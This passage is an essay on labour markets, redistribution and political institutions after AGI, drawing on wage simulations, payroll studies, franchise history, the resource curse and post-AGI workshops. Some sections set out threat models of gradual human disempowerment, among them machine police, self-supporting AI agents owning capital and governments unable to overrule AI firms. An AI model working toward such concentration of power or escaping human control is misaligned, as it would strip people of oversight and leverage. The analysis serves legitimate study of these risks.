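Machines have already displaced one kind of worker, the horse. Gregory Clark, whose estimates of British wages are the most optimistic in the dispute over Engels' pause, points out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the steam engine arrived. Railways had taken over long journeys, but horses still ploughed fields and pulled carts over short distances, and there was more to carry. The internal combustion engine then replaced many of them, and by 1924 fewer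 than two million were left. Clark notes that all the horses could have kept their jobs at some wage, but that this wage would not have paid for their feed.

One relevant difference between people and horses is that people can own property. In Hanson's forecast, a small part of the machines' output would be enough to keep every human in comfort. But many people own very little. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites estimates of the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies.

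People can also vote to share the proceeds. If output grew a hundredfold, a tax of 1 percent would raise as much as the whole economy produces today, so even generous payments would take only a small share of output. It is a political question whether voters could still insist on such a tax once they were no longer needed as workers.

Economists often give a third reason, which is the principle of comparative advantage. David Ricardo used it in 1817 to show that a country can gain from trade even if its neighbour makes everything more efficiently. The same applies to people and machines. Suppose a machine can draft contracts and cut hair, and is better than a person at both:

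| | Contracts per hour | Haircuts per hour | Contracts given up for each haircut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

If a person spends five hours giving ten haircuts, the world loses the five contracts that person could have drafted in that time. But a machine that would have taken an hour to give the same haircuts can now spend that hour drafting 100 contracts. The world gets 95 more contracts and just as many haircuts, so employing the person produces a gain. This is true however good the machines become, as long as people and machines differ in their relative abilities and the machines have other work to do.

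The principle doesn't determine how much the person will earn. If renting the machine costs $1 an hour, a machine haircut costs 10 cents. The person can't charge more than that to a customer who doesn't care whether a person or a machine cuts their hair, and so earns at most 20 cents an hour for two haircuts. If food and rent cost $20 a day, the person would have to work 100 hours a day. If machines were scarce and cost $200 an hour to rent, the same haircuts would earn $40 an hour. In this example the human wage is always a fifth of the machine's rent, and that rent falls as factories build more machines.

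People could ignore the machines and live as they did before, growing their own food and cutting one another's hair, but only if they had land. A defender of comparative advantage could argue that this option would set a floor under their standard of living, but the owners of machines might want the same land for power stations and computers. People who owned enough land would be safe, and everyone else would have to match what the machines' owners were willing to pay for it.

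The customer in the example doesn't care who cuts the hair, but many customers do. Hanson allows for a few jobs that machines don't take over, because some rich people will want other people to serve and entertain them. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society could automate but decides not to. In their model, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything, if there are enough of these jobs.

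The best of the replies seems to be that people would still pay for things only humans could provide, since it doesn't depend on people being more productive than machines at anything. Suppose the economy grew tenfold and people spent 10 percent of their income on such things. Those who provided them would together earn as much as the whole economy produces today, or about one and a half times today's total wages. But the money might go mostly to a few stars. Tastes could also change as machines improved, and a generation that grew up with machine teachers and nurses might not care whether theirs were human.

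### Forecasts of wages and of labour's share

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures in which machines take over tasks at different speeds.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year | They grow by about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
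| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, with the values that Korinek and Suh use, wages end at about 36 percent of their starting level, while output goes on to grow by 18 percent a year. Their model has a single typical household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so it gets much richer as its wages collapse, though the same events would ruin a household that owned nothing.

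In this model, if some tasks always remain for people, wages depend on the speed of automation. With the same values, wages grow fastest in the long run, at 18 percent a year, when 9 percent of the remaining human tasks are automated each year. When 15 percent are automated each year, wages grow by only 6 percent a year. Above 18 percent, tasks are automated faster than new capital can be built, and wages fall to the machines' level and stay there.

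These results assume that people can keep building capital forever. When Korinek and Suh add minerals in fixed supply, which account for a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital. Automating research pushes wages up, because better technology raises the return on everything, including human work.

Growiec and colleagues ask what share of income would go to labour. In their model, output comes from physical capital and thinking, which either people or AI can supply, and they consider three cases. If AI remains a tool, output still depends on how much thinking people can do, and labour keeps a stable share in the long run. If AI takes over some essential tasks completely but not others, displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. Labour's share may fall for a time, but it eventually stabilises.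 If AI can do every essential task, labour's share falls towards zero.

In this last case, income from AI software also shrinks to a negligible share. Software can be copied onto any available machine, so only the machines are scarce, and almost all income goes to whoever owns the computers and robots. A company that owned only the most capable program might earn enormous profits for a while and then lose them.

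Wages could rise even if labour's share of output fell close to zero. If output grew a hundredfold while labour's share fell from two-thirds to 1 percent, the average wage would still rise by half. Workers would be better off than today but far poorer than the owners of capital, who could outbid them if both wanted the same houses.

Growiec and colleagues compare two ways of sharing the owners' income. A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, and a government would have to keep raising it as the economy grew. Universal basic capital gives everyone a stake in companies or machines, so the payments grow automatically. The stakes would have to be unsellable, because otherwise people who needed cash would soon sell them and ownership would become concentrated again. Either policy would work better with international agreement, since owners could move their capital to countries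 that didn't tax it. No country has yet adopted a permanent basic income.

Under such a policy, people could live comfortably without work, and their income could be more predictable than wages are now. But that income would depend on a law or a shareholding, whereas a worker's income depends on having something an employer needs.

### What payroll records show so far

The most detailed evidence on AI and jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and updated a year later. *Canaries* uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly help with or take over, then divides them into five groups.

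The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent.

Young workers did worse. Among those aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among older workers. Employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but were not dismissing them from those jobs at a higher rate.

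Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from the AI company Anthropic on how people use its Claude models. The losses among young workers were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the AI. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This pattern is consistent with Hanson's two effects, although the picture for jobs in which AI helps is less clear in later releases of the Anthropic data.

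Economists at Google blamed the gap on higher interest rates instead, according to Fortune (2026). Remote work is another possible cause. Beginners are harder to train from a distance, so companies whose staff work at home may prefer to hire experienced people, and many jobs people can do from home are also jobs AI can help with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, this time in firms they could follow from 2018.

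| Adjusted for | Gap for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap on their own, but education explains about half. After adjusting for all three, the remaining gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, or AI may be especially good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that a poor market for graduates isn't the whole problem.

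Employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI had also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. Other studies find smaller effects. Ruan cites work by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that workers took up chatbots quickly but their earnings and hours barely changed in the first years.

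None of this evidence yet favours one view of the aftermath over another. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a new technology to change some jobs before others and leave total employment alone. Hanson would expect the same until just before machines took over most jobs, with some workers losing work, as saddle makers did when cars arrived, and others gaining it, as car designers did. Even in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise a little in the early years. The views differ about whether useful tasks for people will eventually run out, and payroll records can't show how many tasks machines still can't do.

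A long fall in experienced workers' pay, together with faster growth and a shrinking labour share, would be much stronger evidence that people were losing their place in the economy. But it might still be hard to tell a temporary change from a permanent one. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse in a similar way at first in both the economy where they later recover and the one where they never do.

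## Whether political institutions would survive the change

People who stopped earning wages would have to live on shareholdings or public payments. Both depend on a government that keeps honouring them, so it would matter whether these people kept a say in government. In most industrial countries, ordinary people won the vote only after decades of industrialisation. Scholars disagree about why those in power agreed to share it, and their explanations have different implications for a world in which machines do the work.

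### Why elites shared the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites gave up power to prevent revolution. An elite facing riots could have promised to pay the poor and kept the vote for itself, but the poor knew it would have no reason to keep paying once the riots ended. Extending the vote made the promise believable because it let a poor majority set taxes even in years without unrest.

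In their model, a poor person earns $y$ a year, and the rich can pay each poor person at most $T$ a year. The poor can threaten a revolution only in a fraction $q$ of years, and they value next year's income at $\beta$ times this year's. If the elite keeps power, it pays only in the years of unrest. Starting from such a year, its promise is worth the same to the poor as a steady income of

$$y + T\,[1 - \beta(1-q)]$$

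With the vote, the poor would get $y + T$ every year. Suppose that $y$ is 10, $T$ is 5 and $\beta$ is 0.95, and that a revolution would bring the poor 12 a year. If they can threaten a revolution in only one year out of ten, the elite's promise is worth 10.7 a year, so they will revolt unless they get the vote. If they can threaten one every other year on average, the promise is worth 12.6 a year, and the elite can keep power by paying them.

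A well-organised working class may get welfare instead of political power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe. Bismarck introduced social insurance, but parliament could not appoint ministers until the end of the First World War.

British politicians were often frank about their motives for reform. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1831 reform bill, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". After his reform, 813,000 people could vote and about 23 million still could not. Riots in Hyde Park in 1866 helped bring about the next reform, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes then rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school went from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900.

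Other accounts give more weight to ideas. Acemoglu and Robinson object that Europeans were reading Rousseau and Paine early in the nineteenth century, but Sweden and Germany became democracies only about a hundred years later. They accept that changing values mostly explain why British women got the vote. They are also sceptical that parties extended the vote to win elections, since Disraeli's Conservatives passed the 1867 reform and lost the election the following year.

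War matters in their account mainly because it causes unrest, as it did in Germany and Sweden in 1918. The sociologist Charles Tilly gave war a larger role in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). He argued that rulers who wanted money and soldiers had to bargain with the people who could supply them, and that political rights were part of what rulers gave in return. *Taxing the Rich* (Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, 2016) finds that mass conscription did much more than wider voting to raise taxes on the rich. If so, some of the redistribution that followed the extension of the vote was actually compensation for military service.

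| Why rulers shared power | What capable machines would change |
|---|---|
| Fear of revolt | Machine police and soldiers would make a revolt much less likely to succeed |
| Need for soldiers | Armies could fight without conscripts |
| Need for taxes | Revenue would come mostly from the owners of machines |
| Competition between parties | Little, as long as elections decide who governs |
| Belief in political equality | Nothing directly, though machines could influence what people believe |

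Machines could remove the leverage people have over rulers who fear or need them. Party competition and belief in equality might survive, but Acemoglu and Robinson think these did less than that leverage to win the vote for the poor.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that nobody can take the vote back, so people who already had it would keep it even when they could no longer threaten anyone. In France, however, all men gained the vote after the 1848 revolution, a law of 1850 took it away from 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon staged a coup the next year. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. But much of that difficulty comes from the resistance that excluded people can put up, which machines would reduce.

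### Losing influence by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning beyond the state. It argues that large social systems serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without people. AI could weaken both kinds of influence without seizing power. David Duvenaud, a co-author, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025) that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what it was told. Each AI might serve a company or a ministry, while competition between those organisations produced a society that none of them had chosen.

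People have influence over companies as workers and customers, because a company has to offer conditions that workers will accept and products that people want. If wages collapsed, as in some of Korinek and Suh's simulations, people would account for less of the economy's spending, and companies could earn more by supplying one another's machines. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power, in which people live well but have a shrinking say, from an absolute one, in which they struggle to afford necessities. A company that kept its human managers might lose business to one that had replaced them. Students who expected this might not train, which would make people even less competitive.

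Culture has also depended on people, because ideas need living people to carry them. The Shakers, an American religious sect, required celibacy and so could grow only by conversion or adoption. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful now. If AI systems wrote most books and songs, kept people company and discussed ideas with one another, a doctrine could spread widely even if it harmed every human who adopted it. Culture might also change too fast for people to notice which ideas were harming them.

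States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 to watch a population of 16 million, and any of them could have talked or quit. A government with capable AI could do the same work with very few people. It could also draw its revenue from AI companies, so a general strike would barely reduce its income. Even a government with good intentions might let AI draft and interpret laws until no citizen could understand them.

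People have often used influence in one area to make up for weakness in another. Nineteenth-century factory workers had little power over their employers, but Parliament limited working hours, and workers who later gained the vote could use it to seek more protection. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would weaken people everywhere at once, so that each loss made the next more likely. For example, a few AI companies might eventually pay most of a country's taxes. The government would then hesitate to enforce a rule that people must review important decisions, because the rule slowed those companies down. Without the rule, machines would take over more jobs, and the companies would have more money for advertising and lobbying. Voters who spent their days with friendly AI companions might see no reason to object. Every step would make somebody richer or life more convenient, so people would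 find it hard to decide where to stop.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while humans lose power. The criticism has some force, because people losing their jobs would still have votes for much of the process, and they could block data centres or bring down governments. A smooth loss of power therefore seems unlikely. But unrest in one country would not stop development in others, and a government frightened by unrest might buy machine police sooner. People could still end up without power after a series of crises.

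### States that live on oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares such a future with countries that depend on natural resources for income. A government funded by oil can stay rich while neglecting its people, but one that depends on taxing their work cannot. In an earlier version of the essay, Drago argued that AGI would be more like coal or oil than like the plough or the steam engine, because developing it takes enormous wealth and a few companies would control it.

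Drago and Laine expect the change to begin inside companies, which would first stop hiring beginners and then lay off people at higher and higher levels. They also expect the rich to stay on top. Talented people without money can now become powerful because people with money need talent. If the rich could buy all the talent they wanted from machines, the existing hierarchy might become fixed.

The evidence from oil is less clear than the comparison suggests. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe many studies linking oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth, but they doubt that a worldwide political curse exists. They trace much of the apparent pattern to particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa.

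Norway is the usual counterexample. It already had a working democracy and an educated population when it found oil, according to *Will good governance cure the resource curse*, an article from Norad, the Norwegian development agency. The researcher Paul Stevens joked that any country hoping to copy Norway would have to start with 4.5 million Norwegians. A study by Mark Thurber and Benedicte Tangen Istad for PESD, an energy research programme at Stanford, describes Norway's management of its oil as messy and political, but finds that the government restrained the national oil company, Statoil, at a few important moments.

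Today's rich democracies would already have strong institutions when AGI arrived, as Norway did when it found oil. But most Norwegians still work outside the oil industry and pay tax on their wages, so their government never stopped needing them. Kuwait may be a closer comparison. It uses mostly oil money to give its citizens free health care and many of them government jobs. It also had one of the most assertive parliaments in the Gulf until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis kept their benefits. A government funded by a machine-run economy could likewise provide generously for its people without giving them a say in how they are governed.

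### Reasons the old rules might hold

The usual argument that political institutions would survive starts with property. People own nearly everything today, and they could enter the new era as shareholders and landlords, living on what the machines produced. Everyone who trades, including the companies that run the machines, needs courts to enforce contracts and records of who owns what. If a government or a group of machines seized ordinary people's property because those people were useless, every other owner would have to worry about becoming useless later. Keeping the existing rules would also be simpler than negotiating new ones. Hanson expects, for similar reasons, that retired humans would keep their property in the em era.

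The argument works best when the weak and the strong rely on the same rules and are hard to separate, but governments have often managed to separate them. In 1942, the United States interned over 100,000 people of Japanese descent, many of whom lost their farms and businesses, while everyone else's property remained secure.

Voters could also act while they still have power. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people who expect their leverage to be temporary should demand something permanent, because promised payments will stop once the threat that secured them is gone. By the same reasoning, voters who expect to lose their jobs should prefer ownership stakes and constitutional rights to a benefit that each new government can cut. But it is hard to know when to act, because wages in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario rise slightly before they collapse, and voters are unlikely to seek constitutional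 change while their pay is rising.

AI itself might help people keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates, systems that would represent a person's interests accurately while keeping up with faster machines. A delegate could read every bill before a legislature and bargain over it with millions of other delegates, even if the person it represented had never heard of the bill. Delegates would make up for people's inability to follow what is happening, but they would do less about the loss of leverage, because even an excellent lawyer gets poor terms when the other side has no reason to satisfy the client. Rich people could also afford better delegates, unless the law gave everyone the same one.

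### What happened to the landowners

Beren Millidge tests the property argument against the Industrial Revolution in an essay on his website. Before industry, a small landowning class held most of the capital and controlled the government, so it was ideally placed to own the factories and railways too. Yet it lost its dominance over the next century or two, peacefully in many countries.

Millidge's main explanation is that the new wealth came in new forms. Factories earned far more than farmland, and their owners could reinvest the profits in more factories. Landowners were used to judging farmland and had little idea what a mill was worth. Even if they had spread their money across the economy, they would have missed many of the fastest-growing firms, which were new and often needed little outside investment. Ordinary investors have the same problem now, since index funds don't include start-ups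 still owned by their founders. Even when investors own a company, its managers know more about it and make most of the decisions. Millidge expects this gap to be wider when the managers are AI systems.

He also argues that the original owners' share must shrink unless they capture all the gains from growth. How fast it shrinks depends on how much of those gains they miss. Suppose people begin by owning everything and never spend their capital. Each time the economy doubles, they receive a fraction $c$ of the new wealth they would need to keep their share constant. Each doubling then multiplies their share by $(1+c)/2$.

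| Fraction captured ($c$) | Share of all wealth after ten doublings | Wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 974 times |
| 90% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

If existing owners captured 99 percent of new value, as in Millidge's example, people's share of the economy would halve after the economy had doubled about 138 times. But he thinks existing owners capture less than half of new value in practice. Even if they captured half, after ten doublings people would own a small part of the economy while being 58 times as rich. Millidge accepts that nearly everyone might live far better than today, but they would have less control.

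In Millidge's account, the new wealth passes to independent AI agents that own capital. Governments could forbid this, and he recommends preventing populations of AIs that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. He sees little direct commercial reason to build them. Under such a ban, the wealth would go to people, though probably to the few who founded the most successful companies. Millidge therefore disagrees with Drago and Laine about whether today's elite would keep its position, but neither outcome would give most people much power.

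Most British landowners kept their property as their power declined, and they filled much of the cabinet until late in the nineteenth century, long after industry had overtaken farming. Millidge thinks that human political power on Earth may similarly outlast human economic power, and that welfare states could pass on a good part of the surplus. But the landowners lost power to other human beings, who wanted much the same laws and whose children could marry theirs. Their experience shows that an old elite can lose control peacefully, but not how the new owners would behave if they were not human.

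### Rebuilding every institution

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) took a position between survival and collapse. He said people would have to rebuild essentially all human institutions, which would be the most ambitious task they had ever attempted. He didn't expect mass unemployment. He thought many people would gather data for AI systems, take part in experiments or help other countries adopt the technology, and that total leisure would rise only slowly.

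Cowen gave the example of a think tank he had seen advertise for one person to do the work of a whole organisation with AI agents. He also expected AI to displace many of the lawyers, financiers and consultants who have done well by following the rules. These people raise money for political parties and often run them, so if two-thirds lost their positions within 25 years, as he supposed, politics would need a new class of leaders.

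Cowen was not confident that rebuilding political institutions would go well. He would be terrified to see Americans rewrite their constitution today, because modern constitutions run to hundreds of pages. Rebuilding would also take time. He expected AI to spread faster than electricity had, but he dismissed the idea that everything could change in a year or two. AI might also keep changing in the meantime. He imagined people working out where legitimate authority should lie, then having to start again three months later because of new models. If that continued, no settled order would emerge. As an economist, he expected the acceleration to level off eventually, though he called this only an intuition.

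Cowen thought a messy rivalry between governments and AI companies was more likely than a government absorbing AI and becoming a kind of super-government. Governments would threaten the companies but also depend on them, much as the Pentagon and Anthropic have clashed, and neither side would win. He called the result "not narrowly democratic in the traditional sense", but still expected powerful AI to do good overall.

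He compared this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one at a time, and left open when it would become a new ship. Counting the institutions that remain doesn't help much in judging whether they have survived, because the same institutions can come to answer to different people. Britain had a monarch, a House of Lords and a House of Commons in both 1832 and 1929, but over that period the electorate grew from 813,000 to about 29 million. Power can also become more concentrated while the institutions remain. Augustus kept Rome's senate and consuls and claimed to have restored the republic, but he commanded most of the army.

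A better test is whether people can still use an institution to change what happens. The present order would have continued, however few of its officials were human, if voters could replace their government and the new one could redirect or switch off the machines that ran the army and the tax office without wrecking the country. If elections changed only who the ministers were, it would be a different order, even with every old institution in place. Cowen's unresolved rivalry lies between these two cases, because an elected government could bargain with the companies that ran the machines but might not be able to overrule them.

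### The search for a stable arrangement

Since 2025, a series of workshops on "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria" has looked for stable arrangements that would protect human interests. After the July 2025 meeting, Duvenaud, one of its organisers, said that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports this remark and his worry that the event would make it look as though experts were calmly handling the problem. He didn't think humanity was obviously doomed, but the best plan he had heard was to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights held.

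Duvenaud had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, which also found no plausible plan, so his verdict is not independent of the paper's. The speakers disagreed. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued from history that technological competition can push states into treating their own citizens worse. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread or die out as rivals compete. In his model, states can keep protecting their citizens' welfare under some conditions, for example when only two states compete. The two-state result would matter much more if the United States and China stayed far ahead of everyone else than if many countries had equally capable machines.

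Richard Ngo accepted that future beings would be very unequal and looked for healthy relationships between them, such as that between parents and children. But parents love their children partly because they evolved to, and the inequality between them shrinks as the children grow up. Aviv Ovadya proposed updating democracy with AI delegates and new ways for very large groups to coordinate.

The second workshop, in San Diego in December 2025, produced no good answer either, although some participants felt they were beginning to agree on how to approach the question. One group thought making AI safe would be fairly easy and wanted to solve the remaining political problems. Another thought it would be hard and hoped the political problems would lead people to stop building AGI.

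Anna Yelizarova pointed out that a proper basic income for the whole world would be enormously expensive. Paying $10 a day to each of about eight billion people would cost roughly $29 trillion a year, about a quarter of world output today. A critic answered that a small share of the wealth created by superintelligence would be enough. Both could be right, since growth would make the same payments much easier to afford. But governments would have to set up the payments either before that growth arrived, when they would still be hard to afford, or afterwards, when the people who needed them would have much less power to insist on them.

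The announcement of the third workshop, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, asked how political systems could adapt once people were no longer necessary, and whether any equilibrium would preserve human values that were a handicap in competition. The talks listed for the May 2026 meeting in Berkeley included one by Paul Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future" and one by David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, on how to pause AGI.
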